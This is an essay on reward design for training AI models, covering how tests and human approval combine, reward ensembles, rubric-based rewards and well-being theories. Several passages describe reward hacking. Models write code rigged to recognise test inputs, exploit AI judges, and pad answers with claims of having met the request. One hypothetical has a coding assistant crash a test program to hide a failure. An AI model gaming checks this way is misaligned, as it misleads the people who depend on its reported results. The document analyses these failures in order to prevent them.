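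A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3 on maths problems with answers that are hard to check automatically. The same model scored 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Part of the benefit probably comes from ranking the failed answers, because a strict checker fails many correct answers written in an unexpected form.

### Whether two proxies are harder to game

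Requiring both signals removes the reward for any trick that exploits only one of them. A confident explanation no longer helps code that fails its tests, and rigged code gains little if a reviewer recognises the trick. The gating experiments support this, at least for small models and the tricks they found. But a combined reward is still a single proxy, so tricks that exploit both signals still earn reward.

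Requiring both signals gives more protection when they make different mistakes. Suppose tests accept 10% of bad programs, and so do reviewers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1% of bad programs, but if they make the same mistakes, both will accept 10%. Training then favours the programs that both accept, including the bad ones.

Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from *ensembles*, groups of reward models that score the same response. A cautious designer can use the lowest score in the group, or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Coste and colleagues (2024) tested these methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the methods always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small Kullback–Leibler penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

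Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used real human preferences rather than the other study's synthetic labels, and trained ensembles of five reward models. The ensembles were more reliable when their models differed in their initial training on general text as well as in their later training on preferences. Picking the best of many summaries with such an ensemble beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five models shared their initial training and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the minimum score generally did worse than other ways of combining the scores, though it had a slight advantage with smaller models on one task.

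The ensembles did not remove flaws that all five models shared. About 8% of the responses in the human preference data for a chatbot contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's responses did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the team rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer facts that could be wrong.

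*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but if the models share a bias, training converges on behaviour that scores well on their biased average. Adding more models of the same kind therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Tests and human approval should share fewer errors than five reward models trained on the same comparisons. A test runs the code regardless of how it reads, and a reviewer can notice when the code is written to recognise the test inputs. But they can still share errors, as in Wen and colleagues' programming study. The judges relied on a few simple tests of their own, so training a model to pass simple tests also led them to approve more of its wrong programs. Errors could also be shared if reviewers see the test results, or if one language model writes both the tests and the review.

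### When almost nothing earns a reward

Hard requirements can also leave a model with too little to learn from. A group whose responses all get the same score teaches the model nothing, and Agrawal and colleagues give the probability of this for a reward of 0 or 1:

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

Here *p* is the chance that a response earns the reward, and *G* is the number of responses in the group. If a fifth of responses pass the tests, a group of eight provides no training signal about 17% of the time. If the rule also requires approval, and people approve of half the responses that pass, *p* falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and a group of eight provides no signal about 43% of the time.

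Even with one signal, every response to a problem often scores zero. Agrawal and colleagues found that this happened to a 7-billion-parameter model on 41.7% of maths problems in a standard set and 79.2% in a harder one. After one full pass through the training data, the figures had fallen only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

Partial credit is one possible remedy. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only programs that passed them all. Partial credit gave the models more feedback but did not reliably produce better programs. A program that passes most of its tests may be no closer to a full solution, and partly correct programs can pull training in conflicting directions. *What Broke & Why* also suggests starting with worked examples or easier tasks, so that the model sometimes succeeds before the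 gate is introduced.

A rule can also relax the requirement only when it gives no information. Agrawal and colleagues use the checker alone whenever some responses pass and others fail. If every response fails, they switch to a learned model's scores for the individual steps. This method improved average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

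Tao and colleagues' method also continues learning when every response fails, because it ranks the failed responses by the reward model's score. A small *α* offers less protection here than it seems to, because normalisation scales the narrow range of scores back up. Training can then reinforce the highest-scoring wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct answer in a mixed group.

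## Beneficial outcomes that a two-signal requirement rejects

A rule that requires both signals gives no reward to a beneficial outcome if either the test or the human judges wrongly reject it. How much this matters depends on how often each signal is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

### A worked example

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outcomes, of which 200 are beneficial. A test passes 90% of the beneficial outcomes and 10% of the others. Raters approve of 80% of the beneficial outcomes and 20% of the others. The errors are independent within each group, so raters approve of outcomes that fail the test as often as those that pass.

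Of the 200 beneficial outcomes, 180 pass the test, and raters approve of 144 of those. The other numbers follow in the same way:

| Case | Beneficial | Not beneficial | Chance of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded and approved | 144 | 16 | 90% |
| Succeeded only | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| Approved only | 16 | 144 | 10% |
| Neither | 4 | 576 | 0.7% |

A conjunctive rule rewards only the outcomes in the first row, so it does not reward 56 of the 200 beneficial outcomes. A *disjunctive rule*, which gives a high reward when either signal is good, rewards the outcomes in the first three rows. It rewards 196 of the beneficial outcomes but also 224 that are not beneficial, so more than half of its rewards are mistakes.

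Of the two mixed cases, "succeeded only" is much more likely to be beneficial than "approved only" because this test is wrong less often than these raters. The reverse would be true with a lax test and careful raters.

When the signals are scores, the simplest disjunctive rule takes the higher one. It gives 0.9 to both the tutoring app's weeks of drill (P) and its pupil-chosen projects (R), but 0.6 to the balanced course (Q), which every conjunctive rule ranked first.

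### When a mixed outcome deserves a reward

Let *B* be the benefit of rewarding a good outcome instead of rejecting it, and *H* the harm of rewarding a bad one. If an outcome has a chance *p* of being beneficial, rewarding it is worthwhile on average when:

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{B}{H} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For "succeeded only", the right-hand side is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. A designer should therefore reward these outcomes if missing a good one is more than 1.8 times as bad as rewarding a bad one. For "approved only", the threshold is 9. Applying the same formula to every row shows which rule is best at each ratio:

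| *B*/*H* | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | Reward nothing |
| 0.11 to 1.8 | Require both signals |
| 1.8 to 9 | Use the test alone |
| 9 to 144 | Accept either signal |
| Above 144 | Reward everything |

Between 1.8 and 9, the best rule is to use the test alone. The raters' opinions are still informative, but not enough to change the decision. If *B* is 3 and *H* is 1, using the test alone is worth 460 in total, compared with 416 for requiring both signals and 364 for accepting either one.

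For an app that suggests diagnoses to a doctor, either signal might reasonably be enough, because the doctor can quickly dismiss a wrong suggestion but may never think of the right one. The requirement should be much stricter for an app that prescribes drugs without a doctor.

These figures describe a system that isn't changing. If training on this reward added enough rigged code to the "succeeded only" row to raise its bad outcomes from 64 to 324, the row's chance of benefit would fall from 36% to 10%, and the threshold for rewarding it would rise from 1.8 to 9.

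### When the signals share errors

It is often unrealistic to assume that the test and the raters make mistakes independently. In the next table, each is wrong as often as before, but their mistakes coincide more often. In the second row, raters approve of 40 of the 80 bad outcomes that pass the test, instead of 16. In the third, they reject 10 of the 20 good outcomes that fail the test, instead of 4. Each cell gives the numbers of good and bad outcomes, then the chance of benefit.

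| Errors | Succeeded and approved | Succeeded only | Approved only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 144 and 16 (90%) | 36 and 64 (36%) | 16 and 144 (10%) |
| More shared false acceptances | 144 and 40 (78%) | 36 and 40 (47%) | 16 and 120 (12%) |
| More shared false rejections | 150 and 16 (90%) | 30 and 64 (32%) | 10 and 144 (6%) |

When both signals wrongly accept more of the same outcomes, requiring both lets through 40 bad outcomes instead of 16. The mixed cases look better than before, because some bad outcomes that only one signal accepted before are now accepted by both. A designer who audited only the mixed cases might decide that the rule was too strict and miss the additional bad outcomes it lets through.

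Good work is likely to fail on both signals when it is so unusual that neither the test's author nor the raters expected it. If 10 good outcomes fail on both signals instead of 4, the disjunctive rule loses those 10, and the conjunctive rule loses 50, slightly fewer than before.

### Missing signals

The outcomes discussed so far have had both a test result and a rating, but often one of them is missing. If a reward specification records a 0 both when a rater dislikes a result and when no rater has seen it, it treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the result.

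The difference is easiest to calculate with odds. Before any signal arrives, the odds that an outcome is beneficial are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Passing the test multiplies the odds by 9 (90% divided by 10%), and failing divides them by 9. Approval multiplies them by 4, and disapproval divides them by 4. A missing signal leaves them unchanged.

| | Raters approve | No rating | Raters disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
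| **Test passed** | 90% | 69% | 36% |
| **No test** | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| **Test failed** | 10% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

An outcome that passes the test and has no rating is nearly twice as likely to be beneficial as one that raters disliked. Requiring approval when there is no rating means rejecting outcomes that are probably good.

Comfort and art are obvious examples of benefits that have no objective test. A letter to a grieving friend may help a great deal, but no program can confirm that. If the designer counts the missing test as a failure, a letter that readers like appears to have a 10% chance of being beneficial instead of 50%. Routing by task avoids this for whole categories of requests because it doesn't require the missing signal.

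In other cases, the person who benefits cannot approve. A newborn in intensive care has measurable oxygen levels but no opinion of the treatment. A nurse can approve on the baby's behalf, which works well if approval is only evidence of benefit, but less well if a person's own approval is part of what makes something good for them, as some philosophers believe.

Treating a missing signal as neutral is safe only if its absence is unrelated to the outcome's quality. Raters may skip answers they find confusing, in which case a missing rating is weak evidence of a bad outcome. The system may also be able to cause the absence. A coding assistant that can crash the test program could turn a failure into "no result", which would raise the outcome's apparent chance of being beneficial from 2.7% to 20%. A designer should treat a missing result as a failure whenever the system could have caused it.

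### Proofs that computers check and nobody understands

Some discoveries pass a reliable test before anyone can judge them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he made with the company's model Claude, consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. No readable paper came with it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version is about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable.

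The proof has passed about as strict a test as exists. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
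- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

All four checks are necessary because Lean code can compile without correctly stating the intended theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released in October with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but an automatic reward for Lean code that compiles would have treated these 38 the same as the others.

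A result can even have both signals when no single argument for it has both. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and found that the two versions do not correspond. The Lean check therefore does not support the written argument, and a reader who approves of the written argument has not judged the one that Lean checked.

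The Riemann proof lacks mathematicians' approval, but they have not judged it to be poor. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

Two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that such results can miss the point of the subject. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

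This is an argument from Goodhart's law. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. If a machine can find solutions without anyone gaining the insight, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of it. The medallists also warned that mass-producing true-or-false statements could damage the field, and that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new ideas or credit earlier work.

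Other mathematicians disagree about how much understanding should matter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems because it helps them understand. He doesn't want to call either attitude wrong. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, thinks what matters is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science.

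Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so a verified machine proof adds to their tools. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury." Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have rewarded people for decades for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at the same thing.

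The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that readability also matters because a traditional proof lets readers check the result themselves, at least in principle, without trusting anyone. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has checked, but that this is basically an appeal to authority.

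A rule that strictly requires both signals would give the Riemann proof the same score as a wrong proof. For this one proof, withholding reward would mostly lose a benefit rather than avoid a harm. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and they can now rely on those theorems whether or not anyone understands the proof. They can also extract its ideas later.

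Readability alone would have been a poor substitute for the test. Torres reports that a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

The medallists worry about the harm from large numbers of such proofs and from what people stop doing because of them. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but discovered a pattern in successive differences of powers that helped him years later. A score for an individual proof cannot measure whether future students will lose experiences like this. The companies have to decide how many famous problems to solve and how quickly, since a reward specification cannot settle that.

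The reward specification affects whether a model learns to explain its work. If only the Lean check earns a reward, training will not favour clear proofs over obscure ones, and clarity may suffer if it takes effort. A gate seems better suited to this case than a strict requirement for both signals. The verified proof would earn a reward immediately, and an explanation that mathematicians found useful would earn more.

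### Sending mixed outcomes for review

A designer can review a mixed outcome before accepting or rejecting it. In the worked example, suppose *B* and *H* are both 1, so requiring both signals is worth 144 − 16 = 128. If a careful review always reaches the right answer but subtracts 0.2 from the total, reviewing the 100 "succeeded only" outcomes subtracts 20 and recovers 36 good ones, which raises the total to 144. Reviewing the 160 "approved only" outcomes would subtract 32 and recover only 16 good ones, so it isn't worth doing.

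Reviewers also make mistakes. If they were wrong 10% of the time in each direction, reviewing the "succeeded only" outcomes would recover about 32 good ones and let through about 6 bad ones. After subtracting the effort of reviewing, the gain shrinks from 16 to 6. Review is therefore most useful when reviewers have something the original raters lacked, such as more time or a chance to see what happened next, as with AlphaGo's move 37.

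Review is slow, which makes it awkward to use in training. Scoring an outcome 0 while it awaits review would teach the system to avoid that outcome. Leaving the outcome out of the calculation until the review is finished is safer, though the system learns nothing from it in the meantime.

When reviewing every outcome is too expensive, designers can still review a random sample. In practice they don't know figures like 36% and 10% in advance, but reviewing 20 randomly chosen outcomes from each mixed case would give a rough estimate. The sample should also include outcomes that were good on both signals, since this group contains any bad outcomes that both signals wrongly accepted.

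### Turning opinions into yes-or-no criteria

A designer can ask raters several specific questions instead of asking only whether they like a result. The answers can provide something like a test where none existed, and they can show why raters disapproved. Raters might disapprove of a result because it is dull or because it prints the expected answers without doing the work, and a designer might accept the first but never the second.

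Wang and colleagues at Nvidia designed reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF) to combine the strengths of checkers and human feedback. In their account, checkers typically err by rejecting correct answers, while reward models typically err by accepting bad ones because they reward irrelevant features such as length. A checker may, for example, mark "180 minutes" wrong because the answer key lists "3 hours".

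They started with about 40,000 pairs of responses, with comments from more than 7,000 people. A language model turned each comment into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly met. They kept a principle only if all three commenters on a response raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. When volunteers checked a sample, the majority agreed with the extracted answer in 88.9% of cases.

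The team then trained a reward model to answer such questions. The reward is the log probability it gives to "yes" minus the log probability it gives to "no". Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this reward raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of general requests with an AI judge, from 44.0 to 55.6. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model raised it only to 47.5. Some of the difference may have come from step-by-step reasoning rather than the principles, because the RLBFF reward model reasoned this way before answering and the ordinary one did not.

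The agreement filter removes careless opinions, but it also removes anything that only one person noticed. The team chose to lose some correct principles rather than train on wrong ones. The filter makes RLBFF less helpful for unusual work, whose merits may be clear to only one reader in three.

Creative writing is harder to break down into criteria. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Writing-Zero* that models trained on ordinary reward models often add long explanations of how well they have met the user's request, even when they haven't. The team instead trained a judging model to compare two pieces of writing. It writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each piece. A writing model trained with this judge improved steadily and was less prone to reward hacking than one trained with an ordinary reward model.

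Jia and colleagues call the judge's scores verifiable rewards, but the judge was trained to predict which piece people preferred. Its scores are therefore still a form of approval, with the reasons written out. AI judges also have biases. When the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce example critiques, the model scored the first piece higher about 60% of the time.

The more common method is a rubric for each request. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

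$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if an AI judge decides that the response meets criterion *k* and 0 if not, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a condolence letter gives a weight of 2 to including a specific memory, 1 to naming the person who died and 1 to avoiding unwanted advice. A letter that includes the memory and the name but also gives unwanted advice scores 0.75. Because the score is a weighted sum, a designer who considers one criterion essential has to make it compulsory separately.

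One way models can game a rubric is to exploit the judge, for example by writing something that only appears to meet a criterion. *Rubric Dropout* measures this by having a second, stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses. The share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects roughly indicates how much the model has learned to exploit its judge, though the stronger judge can also be wrong.

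A model trained on rubrics can also meet every criterion while losing factual precision, relevance and conciseness, if the rubric doesn't mention them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after such training. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

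Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of the criteria at every training step, so the model never optimises exactly the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to tailor its responses to the rubric, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) is designed to repair faulty rubrics before training. Even then, it would be sensible to have people compare some responses without the rubric, because they may notice a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

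## Theories of well-being that require both worth and endorsement

A person's favourable attitude towards something can be *evidence* that it is good for her, as when raters notice a fault that a test misses. The attitude can also be a *constituent* of the benefit, so that the thing is good for her partly because she has that attitude towards it. The calculations about mixed outcomes treated approval as evidence. Many philosophers of well-being treat a person's attitudes as constituents, and some hold that nothing benefits a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it.

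### Evidence, constituents and whose attitude counts

Most people want not to be deceived. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives two explanations. The first is that deception is bad for people, and they want to avoid it because they recognise this. The second is that deception is bad for people only because they don't want it. Both imply that deception harms most of us, but only the first implies that it harms a man who truly doesn't mind being deceived.

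The answer may differ from one thing to another. For pain, Parfit leans towards the second explanation, that pain is bad because we dislike it. Patients who take certain drugs report that a sensation feels the same as before but that they no longer dislike it, and we would call such a drug an effective painkiller.

A designer who combines the two signals has to treat disapproval differently depending on whether approval is only evidence of benefit or a necessary part of it. In the worked example, an outcome that passed the test but that raters disliked had a 36% chance of being beneficial. With a better test, one that passed 99% of beneficial outcomes and 1% of the others, the chance would be 86%, and the raters' dislike would probably be a mistake. But if approval is a necessary part of the benefit, and the person the outcome was meant to help really does dislike it, the chance of benefit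 is zero, however good the test is.

Pallies defines a *welfare attitude* as one that makes its object good for the person who holds the attitude. A rater is usually not the person whose welfare is in question. A teacher who reviews a tutoring app may approve of weeks of drill, and her approval is useful evidence about the quality of the lessons, but it can't replace the pupil's own attitude. Here, the teacher's attitude is called approval, and the term *endorsement* is reserved for the pupil's.

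Even the pupil's own rating is only imperfect evidence of endorsement. She might give the app five stars because she likes its jokes, even if she doesn't care about fractions, or one star after a frustrating lesson in a subject she loves.

### Three families of theory

Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three families, and philosophers still use his classification. All three concern what is good for a person in itself, rather than things like money and medicine, which are good only as means to other things.

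*Hedonism* holds that well-being consists of pleasure minus pain. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker, 2015) describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. For a hedonist, the failure took nothing from her well-being, because her life felt the same as if she had succeeded. Robert Nozick's *experience machine* is a more extreme case. The machine would give you whatever experiences you wanted for the rest of your life, and you would never know they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they care about more than how their lives feel.

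*Desire theories* hold that well-being consists of getting what you want, whether or not you know you have got it. They can explain what went wrong for the detective, who wanted to solve the case and didn't. But they need a rule for which desires count. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a powerful desire for another dose, which is always available. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the drug improves your life. Parfit finds it more plausible to count only preferences about your life as a whole or some large part of it, such as a preference not to be an addict. A developer who measures approval by how often people return to an app is, in effect, counting desires like the one for another dose.

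According to *objective list theories*, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and often pleasure.

### Worthless desires and unwanted goods

The usual objection to desire theories is that people can want worthless things. Richard Kraut's example is a man who wants to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. He hires a crew and a fleet of trucks, and spends his winters doing it. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, supposes that the man gets no pleasure from it, so all he gains is a satisfied desire. John Rawls's example is a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man prefers this even though he knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics instead.

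Desire theorists often reply that only *informed* desires count, those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This removes desires that rest on mistakes, but the icicle man needn't be mistaken about anything. Woodard mentions a further worry, that informed desires seem better than uninformed ones only if some things are more worth wanting than others, as objective theorists hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some philosophers accept that a life of counting grass would be best for a fully informed person with no neurosis who wanted it.

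Lauinger (2013), in *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, distrusts fanciful examples and offers ordinary ones. People want money or fame for its own sake, and some racists want other people to suffer. A racist whose hatred rests on a value judgement he learned as a child, rather than on false factual beliefs, might well keep this desire after learning every fact.

Objective list theories have the opposite problem, because they imply that something can be good for a person who is indifferent to it or hates it. Philosophers call this the *alienation objection*. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner uses the term *resonance* for the missing requirement that whatever is good for someone must engage her in some way.

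One defence is that some goods on the list already include the attitude. Friendship, for example, requires caring about the friend. But a person can have knowledge without caring about it, and Woodard adds that a person might be happy without valuing happiness.

Lauinger argues that remarks like "this is good for you whether you like it or not" are about means. A patient may hate a medicine but benefit from the health it brings, which he does want. Weeks of drill can also be good for a reluctant pupil if they lead to something she cares about. The remaining case is a pupil who hates the lessons and cares nothing for mathematics, the exam or anything the exam might lead to. An objective list theorist can say that her knowledge benefits her anyway, but a believer in resonance has to deny it.

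### The joint necessity model

A theory that requires both worth and endorsement avoids both objections. It does not count knocking down icicles as good for a person, because the activity lacks worth, or the unwanted knowledge, because the person does not endorse it. Parfit suggested this kind of theory at the end of his discussion, without adopting it. He wrote that on this view the hedonists and the list theorists had each "put forward as sufficient something that was only necessary".

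Woodard calls the common structure of such theories the *joint necessity model*. Take any person *S* and any thing *X*. Then *X* is a constituent of *S*'s well-being if, and only if, both of these conditions hold, and it is one because they hold:

- *S* subjectively engages with *X*, for example by enjoying, wanting or pursuing it.
- *X* is objectively good.

"Only if" makes each condition necessary, "if" makes them sufficient together, and "because" adds that they explain why something benefits a person. If people happened to want all and only the things that are objectively good, a desire theory and a joint necessity theory would agree about what benefits each person. But on the desire theory, those things would benefit people only because people wanted them.

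The model differs from *pluralism*, the view that well-being has several kinds of constituent. A pluralist might say that knowledge and pleasure are both good for people, so a person who has only one of them still has some well-being. In most joint necessity theories, well-being has just one kind of constituent, such as enjoyed knowledge, which has to meet two conditions. The model doesn't specify how much each instance adds to well-being. One way to set the amount is to multiply a thing's worth by the strength of the endorsement.

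These theories do not directly support a conjunctive reward rule based on marks and ratings, because marks and ratings can miss both worth and endorsement. A pupil may have learned something valuable that the exam didn't cover, and love the subject while finding the app tiresome. She then meets both of Woodard's conditions, so she has benefited even by the standard of the strictest of these theories. A rule that requires both a good mark and a good rating would still give no reward.

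### Four versions

Woodard reads four philosophers as offering versions of the model. They agree on its structure but disagree about what kind of engagement it requires. Suppose that understanding fractions is objectively worthwhile, and that a pupil sets out to master them and succeeds, but has so far taken no pleasure in it.

| Philosopher | What well-being consists of | Has the pupil benefited? |
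|---|---|---|
| Joseph Raz | Success in pursuing worthwhile goals | Yes, if she pursued the goal wholeheartedly |
| Robert Adams | Enjoyment of the excellent | Only if she enjoys it at some point, perhaps later |
| Shelly Kagan | Having objective goods and enjoying having them | Not while she takes no pleasure in it |
| Richard Kraut | Loving something worth loving, and being related to it in the right way | Yes, if wanting to master fractions amounts to loving it |

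Because of these differences, a designer using Kagan's theory could reasonably ask people "Did you enjoy it?", while one using Raz's would do better to ask "Is this something you were trying to do?"

Raz (2004), in *The role of well-being*, describes the good life as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. Goals, in Raz's sense, include relationships, ambitions and commitments as well as projects. People adopt a goal because they believe it is worthwhile, so a person who succeeds at something worthless hasn't got what he was really after. The success also has to come through his own efforts. Being wholehearted rules out attitudes such as resentment and self-hatred, but it doesn't require a person to have reflected on what he is doing and approved of it.

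Raz also allows exceptions, so he fits the model more loosely than the other three do. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, notes that on Raz's account, meeting a biological need benefits a person without any endorsement. This would cover oxygen for a newborn in intensive care. Woodard points out that Raz calls success in one's goals only the major determinant of well-being, and never quite says that success in a worthless goal contributes nothing.

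For Adams, the enjoyment needn't come at the same time as the good. Adams imagines someone who swims the English Channel. Her hours in the water are mostly cold, tiring and anxious, but she savours the achievement afterwards, and Adams counts the swim as something she enjoys. A rating she gave halfway across would have missed this enjoyment. It is less clear whether enjoyment that arrives decades later counts, and Adams and Kagan both treat such questions as difficult.

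On Kagan's theory, a person is well off if her life contains objective goods and she takes pleasure in them. The pleasure must be *in* the good and properly connected to it, perhaps by being caused by it. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, shows why pleasure at the same moment isn't enough. Someone who eats chocolate while reading poetry but enjoys only the chocolate doesn't qualify. Someone who is pleased to be reading poetry only because it will impress a potential lover doesn't either, because the pleasure is in the effect, not in the reading.

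This condition is easy to miss when combining measurements. If a tutoring app flatters a pupil while teaching her fractions, her test and satisfaction scores may both be high. A rule that multiplies the two scores will then give a high reward, even though she enjoyed the flattery and not the learning.

Kraut's third condition, being related in the right way, excludes cases where a person loves something good but has no part in it, such as that of a music lover who never hears music. By 2007 Kraut had changed his mind and held that satisfying a desire is no part of what makes something good for a person.

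If endorsement is necessary, how people come by a good can affect whether it benefits them. Intropi develops an argument by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti that people are unlikely to endorse what they are forced to do. In Intropi's example, a flight attendant exercises three times a week because her airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without the rule, she would exercise perhaps twice a week and fully endorse it. The rule makes her exercise more but may leave her with less well-being. Olsaretti's claim is about how people usually react, and some do come to value what others first made them do.

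### Hooker's objection

Hooker thinks these theories require too much. He agrees with Raz that the best life consists of successfully pursuing worthwhile goals, but argues that the ingredients of such a life also do some good separately. He calls views like Raz's *combined-element theories* and his own a *separable-element theory*. Its elements are pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy.

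To test whether something belongs on the list, Hooker compares two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life is better for the person living it, he looks for the best explanation of why. A sceptic might say that a life with more pleasure is better only because it must also contain more achievement or friendship. Hooker answers that extra pleasure can come from trivial sources, or even from false beliefs, so it needn't bring any other good with it.

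He then applies this to Raz's theory from both sides. For pleasure, he imagines a man called Ajay, who has had some success in worthwhile goals. Someone introduces Ajay to a drink he can savour each night before bed, or perhaps he starts having delightful dreams, but he doesn't pursue or achieve anything more than before. Hooker thinks Ajay is still a little better off, so pleasure can benefit a person without any worthwhile pursuit. He allows that such pleasures may be minor, and even that no quantity of them would be worth giving up a significant amount of friendship or knowledge.

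The opposing case is a woman who spends years resenting a relationship she didn't choose. Eventually she sees that it was a blessing, and perhaps the most significant thing in her life. She might then think that she had been better off than she realised. Hooker argues that if this thought is true, it was true before she had it, and would have been true if she had died without having it. Her resentment was a loss that might have outweighed the benefit of the relationship, but it didn't cancel that benefit.

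One weakness of the example is that the woman eventually endorses the relationship. Readers may be responding to that endorsement, which a theory like Adams's could count as delayed enjoyment. The real test is the version in which she dies still resentful, where it is less obvious that the relationship did her any good.

Hurka offers a cleaner case, in which Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money, has no interest in the game itself, and would count blades of grass if that paid better. His life is otherwise full of pleasure, since he loves people, enjoys walking down green fairways in the sunshine, and is pleased to be earning so much. If golf does him no good unless he endorses it, his life would go just as well for him if he earned the same money by counting grass instead. Hurka finds this hard to accept and thinks the life with golf is significantly better.

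An earlier example by the philosopher Alexander Sarch compared a man who can't feel pleasure or pain but achieves remarkable things with the same man watching paint dry. The achiever's life is so bleak that a reader might hesitate for that reason alone to say it goes well. Hurka's golfer isn't joyless, so bleakness can't explain a reader's judgment about his life. But a reader could still doubt whether the excellence of the golf is good *for Woods* or just admirable.

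### How far the replies go

A defender of joint necessity can reject Hooker's verdicts. Woodard points out that hedonists also deny that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone, and few philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to hedonism. The comparison is fair, but a hedonist has to reject only the verdict about the resented relationship and can agree that Ajay is better off, while a strict joint necessity theorist has to reject both verdicts. The other replies try to make this easier by explaining the verdicts or by bringing the cases within the theory.

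Raz's reply concerns pleasures like Ajay's. In a passage that Hooker quotes, Raz imagines lying in the sun on a beach or catching sight of a pretty rose. He says these pleasures are real, and valuable as pleasures, but don't make his life better or more successful because they have no bearing on it as a whole. It would be different for a flower lover who makes sure her life has room for such things, because seeing the rose would contribute a little to something she is committed to.

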